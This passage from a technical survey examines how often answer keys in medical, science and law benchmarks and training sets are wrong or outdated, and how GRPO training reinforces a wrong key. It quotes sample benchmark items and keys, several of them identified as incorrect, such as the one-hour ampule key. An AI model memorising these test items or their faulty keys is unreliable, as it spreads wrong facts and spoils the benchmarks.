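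*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of 142 questions on current Australian clinical rules, is not a licensing exam, but its keys are unusually well documented. Epstein, a general practitioner, recorded the source, date and exact sentence behind each key, and a program checks that the sentence is still on the source's web page. Even so, the key to a question on acute rheumatic fever did not follow the current guideline. Epstein corrected it in October 2026, after 28 models had been tested. The program can't detect whether a newer edition has replaced the page it checks.

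Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit upheld only three flags for outdated keys and 22 for wrong ones. It may have missed some outdated keys, because the auditor saw the question, the options and the key but not the current guideline. Saab and colleagues did not ask their doctors to consult a current guideline either.

Comparing models' answers with the key is also a poor way to find outdated keys, because the models may have learned the same outdated rule. Epstein tested each model with and without the text of the relevant rule. Of 791 failures, 684 were wrong answers that became right once the model was given the text, so in those cases the models could apply the current rule but did not produce it without the text. Epstein could not generally tell whether the models were using an older version of the rule or none, but a few of the wrong answers did state an older rule. If an exam key used that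 older rule too, the model's answer would match it and the comparison would not flag the question.

A mistaken key is sometimes hard to tell from an outdated one. In one of the 107 questions that every model missed, apparently about resuscitation, the models all chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the key's answer is to check the pulse. Guidance on the order of these steps has changed over the years, so the key could be either.

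Correct answers vary by country as well as over time. MedQA follows American practice and MedMCQA Indian practice, and some of the wrong answers in Epstein's test gave another country's rule. A key that was right for the people who sat the exam can be wrong for a patient elsewhere. Calling this the examiners' error would be unfair, but a developer who trains a model for use in several countries still has to deal with it.

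### From test questions to training questions

For reinforcement learning, the keys in the training splits matter most. Saab and colleagues checked MedQA's test split, and Nananukul and Kejriwal used that split and a sample of MedMCQA's validation questions. Developers train on different questions, 10,178 in MedQA and 182,822 in MedMCQA.

MedQA's training and test questions come from the same kind of exam, so we can reasonably expect similar error rates. At those rates, the training set would have about 295 wrong keys (2.9%) and about 750 defective questions (7.4%). These extrapolations are at least as uncertain as the doctors' judgements they are based on.

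MedMCQA's key error rate is harder to estimate, because Nananukul and Kejriwal do not break down the upheld flags by dataset. All twelve models missed the same 4.8% of its questions, about five times the share in MedQA, and the damaged questions in *Medmarks* also suggest less careful preparation. But the models scored lower on MedMCQA overall, so part of the difference is probably because its questions are harder. Human experts reportedly match 90% of its keys, so an error rate far above 10% is unlikely unless the experts repeat the exam's mistakes.

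If even 1% of the keys in MedMCQA's training split were wrong, more than 1,800 questions would be affected, which is more than the whole MedQA test set contains.

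## How often are the keys of expert science questions wrong?

Experts dispute roughly 15 to 30% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), depending on the subject and on what they count as a fault. Panels of three doctors unanimously rejected 2.9% of the keys in MedQA. Specialists wrote HLE's questions and worked out the answers themselves, but HLE's makers kept a question only if leading AI models failed to give the recorded answer, which is especially likely when that answer is wrong.

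### How HLE's makers chose the questions

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors first tried each question on leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 met this condition. Expert reviewers then rated these questions for subject and complexity, and the best were picked in a second round. Each question was supposed to have a single, objectively correct answer, but reviewers did not have to verify the contributor's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

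Five minutes is very little time for questions at this level. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* spent a median of 29 minutes on each hard licensing question, even though those questions were multiple-choice.

After the exam's release, a bug bounty invited the public to report errors. Scale AI, one of the exam's two makers, removed the errors this turned up, along with questions that a web search could easily answer, and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. This produced the current set of 2,500 questions in April 2025. Removing searchable questions keeps the exam hard, but it also removes the questions whose keys are easiest to check.

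### FutureHouse checks the chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in HLE while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It published an audit in July 2025, after the clean-up. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post that quotes the audit at length, reports that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature.

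In its audit, FutureHouse had experts in biology and chemistry evaluate each answer together with its author's rationale, and used its research tools to search for published evidence. It then released 149 questions that had passed human and AI checks as a separate set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the faulty answers as incorrect or misleading, which is a broader category than wrong keys.

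One disputed question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The key is oganesson, element 118. The question's author presumably chose it because it is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon, and almost none of it exists. FutureHouse objected on several grounds. Chemists predict that oganesson is a solid, and some argue that it is too reactive to be called noble. Physicists have made only five atoms of it. Published estimates of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, don't count it as terrestrial matter.

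Someone working from those estimates would probably answer radon. Whether the key is wrong depends on what "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter" mean, so it is safer to call the question defective. Either way, a model that answered radon would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question get into the exam.

A pharmacy question has a more clearly wrong key. It asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable once opened in a sterile environment, and the key is one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard on sterile preparations and concluded that the one-hour limit applies only to vials, while ampules should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. The mistake may have come from a slide in a California pharmacy board presentation, which also leads AI research tools to answer one hour. An agent that searches the literature could therefore have approved this key, so a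 human check was needed.

The evidence against a third key is weaker. The question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, feed on, and the key is nectar. The author's rationale mentions several papers that recorded this, but FutureHouse could not find them. It found studies reporting nectar feeding in related insects, but not in snakeflies. This doesn't contradict the key, which an old or poorly indexed observation could still support.

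The published margin of ±3.7 points also looks too narrow. A 95% margin that small would require a simple random sample of about 580 questions, probably more than HLE has in these subjects. With a sample of 150, 3.7 points would be the standard error, and the 95% interval would be about 22 to 36%. The margin could be smaller if the audit covered most of the available questions, but if FutureHouse reported a standard error by mistake, the real 95% margin is about twice the published one.

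### The makers' lower estimate

Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. Before releasing the exam, they had audited it in two main rounds, each on a sample of 200 questions, and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. For the revision, they commissioned another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a rate of about 18%.

The two estimates differ in three respects:

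- **Sample.** FutureHouse examined text-only chemistry and biology questions. The makers' sample included health, where experts often disagree.
- **Reviewers.** The makers' 18% requires more than one expert to dissent. When a single dissenting expert was enough, the figure rose to 25%, which Phan and colleagues say is close to FutureHouse's approach.
- **Definition.** FutureHouse counted answers that conflicted with published evidence. Phan and colleagues counted disagreement between experts, which can arise from a wrong key, a vague question or a mistaken reviewer.

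Most of the 11-point gap therefore disappears under similar rules for flagging questions. The 25% figure is just outside FutureHouse's published interval, but within the wider interval that a sample of 150 would give.

Phan and colleagues regard an 18% disagreement rate as normal for difficult, expert-level tests, but a comparison with MedQA suggests that ordinary disagreement doesn't explain all of it. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a single doctor rejected a MedQA key about 15% of the time, and requiring three doctors to agree cut this to 2.9%. In HLE, requiring more than one dissenter only cut the rate from 25% to 18%. Reviewers who make unrelated mistakes rarely object to the same question, so a larger share of the objections to HLE than of those to MedQA probably reflects real faults. This inference is uncertain because the panels worked under different rules and experts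 can share a misconception.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of reasoning in HLE's physics questions, selected 99 text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and a specific final answer. On close review, 16 had a recorded answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. That is a wrong-key rate of 16% in the strict sense, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 10 to 25%. The study excluded multiple-choice and pure recall questions, so the rate may not hold for the rest of the physics section.

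Other questions in that sample had more than one defensible answer. One requires a calculation with Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. The key is based on a maximum of 10 million cycles, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

### Alibaba's repaired version

In February 2026, a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). They verified 668 as correct, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

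In the first of two stages, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately, and several models tried each question up to eight times. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if they found nothing wrong with its wording or answer. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable. Models proposed further corrections, and a final group of experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

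More than 27% of HLE's keys are right, because many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the rationale, which does not affect scores. The uncertain group contains questions that the experts could not settle, including some from outside mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, the only fields in which the team attempted repairs.

The test scores allow a better estimate of how many revisions matter. Zhai and colleagues compared models' scores on the text-only exam before and after revision, both on the whole set and on the questions whose wording or key they had changed. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, gained 38.04 points on those repaired questions and 9.95 points on the whole set. No other question changed, so the repaired ones must make up 9.95/38.04 of the set, or about 26%. The same division gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two, whose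 listed gains differ between the paper's table and its text.

The table shows the five consistent models. The last column is calculated from the others, using the 26% share.

| Model | Whole set, original | Whole set, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
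| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Zhai and colleagues report that scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or key had been wrong. The overall ranking stayed the same, as it did when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed suspect medical questions, but the gaps between models changed. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7 points on the original exam and by 5 on the revised one. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

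The 26% includes repairs that only restored damaged notation or corrected a fact in the question, so it still isn't a key error rate. One chemistry question couldn't be solved because it gave the wrong molecular masses. But Zhai and colleagues classified most faults in the answers as incorrect answers, 97% in biology and medicine and 89% in mathematics. One medical key gave the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem, as the site of the damage that causes a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. That nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain. A physics key relied on a negative value for an energy that has to be positive.

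The experts judged 38% of the answers invalid among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage. If these subjects passed at the same rate as the exam overall, about 28% of all biology and medicine keys would be wrong. That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, but the subjects' pass rate may have been different. Zhai and colleagues also knew of FutureHouse's audit, so the two results may not be fully independent.

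Some of the corrections are debatable. A computer science question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the full model then accepts or rejects. The question asks what share of drafts is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics processors carry out the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer thinking of real hardware could defend the old key.

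### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong keys, so 950 keys are right and 50 are wrong. The organisers keep only the questions on which models fail to match the key. The models match the key on 80% of the correctly keyed questions, which removes 760 and leaves 190. They match it on only 10% of the wrongly keyed questions, which removes 5 and leaves 45. The exam now has 235 questions, and 45 of them, or 19%, have wrong keys, almost four times the original rate. The calculation is the same as for the share of wrong keys among a model's misses, because the filter keeps only the misses.

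The effect gets worse as models improve. If they correctly answered 95% of the correctly keyed questions in the example, only 47 or 48 of those would remain alongside the 45 with wrong keys, and nearly half of the exam's keys would be wrong. The filter can remove a multiple-choice question with a wrong key, because a model may pick that key by chance. A model is much less likely to match a wrong number or formula by accident, so short-answer questions with wrong keys nearly always pass.

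HLE's numbers are close to those in the example. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, or 19%. If 90% of the wrongly keyed submissions passed, an initial error rate of about 4% would have been enough to produce the 18% that Phan and colleagues found in biology, chemistry and health, and 6% would have produced FutureHouse's 29%. Neither rate would be surprising for difficult questions that one person wrote and nobody had yet checked. This calculation is rough, because some attempts may have been new versions of the same question, and because the reviewers cut the 13,000 much further and presumably caught some of the wrong keys.

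FutureHouse blames contributors' incentives. When no model gives a contributor's answer, the contributor has good reason to check it again, but under HLE's rules that result meant the question qualified. Wrong keys could build up even if contributors were careful and honest, although looking for questions that models would get wrong probably encouraged ambiguous ones like the noble gas example.

The scores on HLE-Verified fit this explanation. All five models in the table did at least as well on the repaired questions as on the rest, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and 24% on the rest. If a question got into the exam only because its key was wrong, it may have been fairly easy all along. The pattern could also have arisen because models helped to propose the repairs, which could have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. Another possible reason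 is that "the rest" includes the uncertain questions, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

Dropping training questions on which the policy always matches the key saves computing time, but it can also raise the share of wrong keys. In Liu and colleagues' trial, Llama 3.1 8B matched the key all five times on 1,970 of MedQA's 10,178 training questions. If about 295 of the 10,178 keys are wrong and none of them belongs to those 1,970 questions, dropping the 1,970 would raise the key error rate from 2.9% to 3.6%. Keeping only the 4,393 questions that the model never matched could raise it to as much as 6.7%. These increases are much smaller than HLE's because the model was weaker and the filter removed fewer questions.

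### HLE-Diamond, GPQA and newer physics problems

HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, 60% fewer than the original. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. The company's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists HLE-Diamond as a current test and the original HLE as a legacy one. A higher score on HLE-Diamond could come from better keys, easier questions or both, so it can't be used to work out how many of the original keys were wrong.

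There is much less evidence on GPQA, the other specialist-written set. *Humanity's Last Hallucination*, an audit by an independent researcher, argues that both GPQA and HLE are scientifically unsound. The audit took questions that models kept failing, had two models judge them and then added a manual review. Because it started from failures, the share of bad questions in its sample would greatly overstate the rate in GPQA as a whole. HLE's rates can't be applied to GPQA either, because the two exams went through different checks.

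Answer keys can be wrong even when experts have worked through the problems themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. Even three such cases would mean that 6% of the keys were wrong. At that rate, if a model missed 2% of the correctly keyed problems, about three quarters of its apparent mistakes would really be errors in the key.

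None of these audits covers the science questions that developers use for training. *DeepSeek-R1* used 22,000 of them. Nearly half were in chemistry, and MMLU's college chemistry questions had one of the highest key error rates. HLE's error rates probably don't apply to ordinary exam questions, because HLE selected questions that AI models got wrong. But even if only 1% of the keys were wrong, training would reward the wrong answer on 220 of the 22,000 questions.

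## How reliable are the keys of law question sets?

Law keys seem to be wrong about as often as medical ones, but researchers have checked far fewer keys in law than in medicine or science. In MMLU's professional law subject, Gema and colleagues found 2 wrong keys in a sample of 100 questions, which is close to the 2.9% that panels of doctors rejected in MedQA. Another 16 questions had other defects, and most of those had more than one correct option. Many law sets also do not record which country's law their keys follow, or from which year.

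### MMLU's three law subjects

The table shows the results for the 100 audited questions in each subject. All 300 questions had at least one correct option.

| Subject | Questions in MMLU | Sound | Unclear question | Unclear options | Several correct options | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 82 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| International law | 121 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
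| Jurisprudence | 108 | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For professional law as a whole, the 95% interval is about 12 to 27% for defective questions and 0.6 to 7% for wrong keys. The subject could therefore have between about 10 and 100 wrong keys. Questions with several correct options are the bigger problem. Scaling up from the sample gives about 170 of them in professional law, nearly four-fifths of the estimated total for all of MMLU.

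The main cause Gema and colleagues name is that the questions rely on US law without specifying it. They add that legal principles are open to interpretation, so some questions have no definitive answer. Their error categories do not include a missing jurisdiction, so the counts don't show how many of the 18 defects it caused. The annotators probably passed many questions by assuming that US law applied. A lawyer in another country who applied the same checks strictly could reject far more than 18%.

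The questions in international law and jurisprudence have fewer defects. Most of the questions in each subject come from a single textbook, which made the keys easier to check against the source, and neither subject depends much on one country's rules.

Deciding whether a second option is also correct takes legal judgement, and two annotators could easily differ. Gema and colleagues measured agreement in five subjects and found kappas from 0.64 to 1, but they did not include professional law.

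Some models did at least as well on the defective law questions as on the sound ones, which may be a sign of memorisation. But there were only 18 defective questions, so a score of about 70% on them has a margin of roughly 20 points either way. The missing jurisdiction may also have made little difference to the scores, because a model that assumes US law by default does no worse when US law isn't specified.

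Removing the defective questions did not clearly raise scores either. In the 2025 version of the audit, three of ten models scored higher on the sound law questions than on the original ones, two scored the same and five scored lower, with changes ranging from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 5. The original scores probably cover all 1,534 questions rather than a sample of 100, because three models have the same original score of 67% but different ranks, and on 100 questions they would have tied. The cleaned scores cover only 82 questions, and every change is within their margin of error of about 10 points.

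### Portuguese exams rewritten by a model

In *LegalBench.PT*, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) reported a higher key error rate, about 12%, for a set that a language model had helped to write. They collected 341 exams with solutions from the University of Lisbon's law faculty. Most of the questions called for long written answers, so OpenAI's GPT-4o converted them into multiple-choice, true/false and matching questions. After filtering, 4,723 questions remained.

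A practising lawyer on the team reviewed 33 of these questions. Four had wrong keys, and five needed clearer wording or better legal terminology. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the share of wrong keys is wide, from about 5 to 27%. All 33 questions came from only two fields, EU law and civil procedure.

Canaverde and colleagues also had 22 Portuguese lawyers answer questions from the set. The lawyers could consult legal texts and the internet, but not other people or language models. Two lawyers answered each of 350 questions and agreed on about 62% of them. Of the answers they agreed on, 11.1% differed from the key. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that this may be the more accurate estimate of the key error rate, because it comes from a larger and more varied sample.

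However, two lawyers can agree on a wrong answer. In these pairs, each lawyer matched the key about 74% of the time on average. Suppose that every key was right and the lawyers' mistakes were independent. On a true/false question, two wrong answers are always the same, so the share of agreed answers that differ from the key would be:

0.26² / (0.74² + 0.26²) ≈ 11%

The share would be about 4% if there were four options and mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong ones. Shared mistakes could therefore account for much of the 11.1%, especially if some wrong options were more tempting than others.

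A small follow-up also casts doubt on the higher figures. Two lawyers had missed 32 of 100 questions between them. Canaverde and colleagues showed them the recorded solutions and received comments on 13 of the misses. The lawyers attributed seven to lapses of attention and called the other six questions ambiguous, with both the key and their own answer defensible. They called none of the 13 keys wrong. If 11 or 12 of the 100 keys had been wrong, they would have accounted for about a third of the misses, and so for about four of the 13. The lawyers may have deferred to the recorded solutions, but the true rate of wrong keys could well be below 12%.

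None of these figures can be applied to ordinary law exams, because GPT-4o may have introduced many of the errors when it rewrote the questions.

### Sets that lack a full audit

No published audit appears to give a key error rate for LegalBench, a large collection of US legal reasoning tasks, or for the best-known question sets based on bar exams, court decisions and law school exams. How their makers obtained the keys gives some idea of what errors the keys could contain.

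*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) introduced Bar Exam QA, which combines past questions from the US multistate bar exam with practice questions from a 2013 workbook. For each past question, a law student found a passage to support the recorded answer. This partly checked the key, since a badly wrong answer would be hard to support, but someone looking for support may not notice that another option is just as good.

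*When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021) describes CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 questions generated automatically from US court decisions. Each question quotes a passage in which a judge cites an earlier case, and asks which of five statements gives that case's holding, the legal point it decided. The key is the statement the judge attached to the citation, so a later change in the law cannot make it wrong. But the wrong options are the most similarly worded holdings from other cases, and one of them might fit the passage equally well. A law student matched 94% of the keys, which suggests that such questions are uncommon.

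*LEXam* (2025) is a question set based on 340 law exams and covers Swiss law. Three legally trained reviewers scored 50 model-written answers against the recorded solutions. They took the solutions as correct because they were testing an automatic grader, but they replaced one of the 50 questions because of concerns that it relied on information it didn't include.

Other developers rely on official keys. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) treats the Korean government's exam files as a guarantee that the answers are correct, and drops any question for which the files allow several answers. Removing ambiguous questions this way takes little work, because the exam body has already identified them. But an official key only reflects the law at the time of the exam. *JBE-QA* (2025), which uses Japanese bar exam questions, acknowledges that its keys may no longer match the law after a revision.

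Some of the keys in *JEC-QA* (2019) are probably out of date. Its questions come from China's national judicial exam, and it appeared before the Civil Code of 2021 replaced the country's separate statutes on contracts and property. Many of the old rules carried over into the Code, so the set's age doesn't show how many of its keys are now wrong.

A few developers have had lawyers check their material. For *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean set of true/false questions, three attorneys checked that every label was legally correct, relied on Korean authorities, and was not made ambiguous by a missing fact. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Query to Counsel*, reviewed the reference answers to the legal consultation questions in LawBench, a widely used Chinese set. They found "a substantial number of flawed responses", including wrong legal conclusions and misread statutes. A language model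 flagged possible errors and suggested changes, which legal professionals then reviewed line by line. These reference answers are written responses from consultation websites, so the finding is weak evidence about exam keys.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that the developers of another set inspected 50 randomly chosen problems from their reinforcement learning data, which a language model had labelled. One could not be answered because the source lacked information. The labelling errors in the others were minor enough that experts could still work out the correct outcome. One unanswerable problem in 50 is 2%, with an interval of about 0.4 to 10%. The developers had corrected the test questions by hand but left the training questions as they were.

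### A key that needs a country and a date

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gives an example of a question whose correct answer has changed. A woman insured under Thailand's social security scheme died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age lump sum. The Thai Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section then in force, dating from 1999, did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings as heirs when there is no closer relative.

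| What the question specifies | Can the sister receive the money? |
|---|---|
| Only the family's circumstances | No single answer, because countries' rules differ |
| The circumstances and Thailand | No under the 1999 text, yes under the 2015 text |
| The circumstances and Thai law as it stood in 2014 | No |
| The circumstances and Thai law as it stands in 2026 | Yes |

If a dataset recorded only the family's circumstances and the answer "no", its key would have been right for a Thai exam in 2014 but wrong for one today. Adding "under Thai law as it stood in 2014" to the question makes the key permanently correct, while changing the answer to "yes" would fix it only until the law is next amended.

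Sometimes the year alone is not enough to tell which law applies. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a person drove drunk in 2011. Drunk driving became a crime in China on 1 May that year, so whether the person committed a crime depends on the month.

The date also has to belong to the right event. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* that courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events took place, with some exceptions. A Chinese court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply the law from before the Civil Code. A question about such a case needs to include the date of the guarantee, because the date of the exam would not settle which law applies.

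Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined what 53 law question sets from 19 jurisdictions record about time, but did not check whether the keys are right. Only 10 sets date every question, only 9 identify the version of the statute behind the answer, and none tests whether models choose the right version. *LEXam* and *JBE-QA* date their questions, LegalBench does so in part, and *JEC-QA*, CaseHOLD and Bar Exam QA do not.

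### How fast law keys go out of date

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also checked their own earlier set, NitiBench, whose main part has 3,729 questions based on Thai statutes as they stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current text. One cited the section on the minimum age for marriage, which a 2025 act had changed.

A key can still be right after the law it cites is amended, because some amendments change only the wording. Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted the questions in the new set, NitiBench+, by the kind of amendment, and the rule itself had changed in 428 out of 759. If the same proportion held for the earlier set, about 1.3% of its citations would refer to a rule that had changed within two years, and some of the answers to those questions would stay the same.

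Older collections contain far more outdated law. Bui and Tran Minh (2026), in *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, traced the citations in 78,361 published answers to legal questions in Vietnam and found that 36% of the answers cite a law no longer in force. This is not the error rate of the keys either, because a new law often keeps the rules of the one it replaces. But even a recent answer can be out of date, as in one of their examples, which cited a provision that a new law replaced within days of the answer's publication.

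Models tend to apply the newer law. Huang and colleagues gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under the older statutes. Yet the models identified which law a given provision came from at least 88% of the time. A hint about the date of the law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 13% to about 50%.

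These models were given the facts of each case. On an exam question without a date, they would probably assume current law even more readily. If the key follows a repealed rule, a model that correctly applies the new one would be marked wrong.

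## What does a training update do when the key is wrong?

When the key is wrong, a GRPO update makes the recorded answer more likely and the correct answer less likely, if at least one rollout gives the recorded answer. If none does, all rollouts score 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. The damage therefore depends heavily on how often the policy already gives the recorded answer.

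### One wrong key, eight rollouts

Suppose C is the correct answer to a four-option question, but the key lists B. In eight rollouts, the policy answers C six times, B once and A once. Only the B rollout matches the key, so it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven gets about −0.38, as with any single match in a group of eight.

With the right key, each C rollout would have had an advantage of +0.58, and the A and B rollouts −1.73 each. The wrong key makes the advantage of every correct rollout negative. It also gives the largest advantage possible in a group of eight to the single B rollout, a mistake by a policy that usually gets the question right. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that when a share s of the rollouts match the key, each match has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s).

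The table shows the effect on a toy policy that consists only of a probability for each answer letter. The step size is 1, far larger than in real training, so that the change is visible.

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage of each rollout | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.38 | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| B (key) | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| C (correct) | 6 | 0 | −0.38 | 75.0% | 65.8% |

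A becomes slightly more likely despite its negative advantage. The update pushes down six C rollouts but only one A rollout, so it lowers C much more strongly. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, A gains some of what C loses.

The arithmetic is the same if B and C are both correct, as in many of the defective questions in MMLU's professional law subject. The policy still moves away from one right answer, but towards another, so it learns an arbitrary preference rather than a wrong answer.

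### Active and inactive wrong keys

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the policy has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so in practice the distinction is one of degree. If the policy gives the recorded answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of G rollouts does so is:

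1 − (1 − p)^G

| Probability of the recorded answer | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Larger groups usually give a better estimate of the policy's success rate, but they also activate more wrong keys, as do repeated passes over the questions. If the policy gives the key's wrong answer 1% of the time, that key has an 8% chance of being active in one group of eight and a 55% chance of being active at least once in ten passes.

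Most wrong keys in multiple-choice sets are active because there are so few options. A policy that guesses among four options picks the recorded one a quarter of the time, so 90% of groups of eight answers contain it. In free-form mathematics, a wrong key may be a number the policy would never produce. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes altering maths answers by adding or subtracting a number up to 10 or changing the sign. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers altered, probably in part because many of the altered keys were inactive.

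Free-form answers also limit how many rewards a wrong label can corrupt. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where a model's most common answer to each question served as the label. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and rightly scored 0. On a four-option question with a wrong key, a policy that guesses at random gets the wrong reward half the time, because 25% of its rollouts match the key and wrongly score 1, and another 25% are correct and wrongly score 0.

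Some wrong multiple-choice keys still have no effect on the model. For example, one wrong key in MMLU gives sending army teams as the way to prevent Ebola. A capable model would rarely choose that answer, so eight rollouts would probably all miss it. The question would then waste computing time without making the model better or worse.

GRPO provides that protection because it compares rewards within the group. PPO instead compares each reward with a second network's prediction. If that network predicts a reward of 0.75 and every correct rollout scores 0, those rollouts can all get negative advantages even though no rollout gave the recorded answer. An inactive key can therefore do harm under PPO until the second network learns to predict a low reward on that question.

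The worst case is a key that records a common misconception, because the policy has probably learned the same mistake from its original training text. If a training set contained the Humanity's Last Exam question about opened ampules, many rollouts would probably match its wrong key from the start.

Wrong keys of this kind may be common in medicine. Med-Gemini gave the recorded answer on more than half of the MedQA questions whose keys the doctors' committees rejected. If the doctors were right, most of those keys would be active for a similar model.

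### How fast the recorded answer takes over

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive an exact formula for the update from one question. If k of G rollouts match the key, the update is:

√(k(G − k))/G × (average gradient of the matching rollouts − average gradient of the others)

A rollout's gradient is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make that rollout more likely. In the example, k is 1 and G is 8, so the first factor is √7/8, about 0.331. This factor is largest when half of the rollouts match the key. The update makes the B rollout more likely and the other seven less likely on average.

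For a large group, the update can be written in terms of p, the policy's probability of giving the recorded answer:

1. Let r be the reward for a response y, and let π(y) be the policy's probability of producing it. The gradient of p, written ∇p, is the average of r × ∇log π(y) over the policy's responses.
2. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which approaches p as the group grows. This leaves the average unchanged, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over all responses.
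3. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which approaches √(p(1 − p)).

The update for a large group is therefore:

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

This is also the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), a result that *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) credits to Davis and Recht. The formula contains p, the probability of the recorded answer, but not the probability of the correct one. Raising p therefore raises accuracy when the key is right and lowers it when the key is wrong.

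GRPO divides by √(p(1 − p)), which gives extra weight to answers that are rare or nearly certain. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits this division. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, the factor for a group with one match in eight is 66% of its maximum in GRPO and 44% in Dr. GRPO. Dropping the division therefore weakens the effect of rarely chosen keys, whether wrong or right.

Suppose a model is trained on one question in isolation, and a single number controls the odds of the recorded answer. In *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the equation for accurate rewards makes p, the probability of the rewarded answer, grow at a rate proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5. If the key is wrong, the rewarded answer is the wrong one, and its probability grows slowly at first, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%.

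By their solution, a recorded answer that starts at 1% needs about four times as many updates to reach 50% as one that starts at 12.5%. One that starts at 40%, as a common misconception might, needs less than a fifth as many as the one that starts at 12.5%. The gap is wider with real groups, because small groups often miss rare answers. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight gives, on average, 93% of the large-group update when p is 50%, but 54% when p is 5%.

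These formulas leave out clipping and the penalty for moving away from a reference model, which limit how far the policy can move whether or not the key is right.

### Why repetition does not cancel a wrong key

Many experiments on unreliable rewards add random errors and redraw them each time a question is used, so the errors partly cancel over repeated passes. A wrong key, however, rewards the same wrong answer every time.

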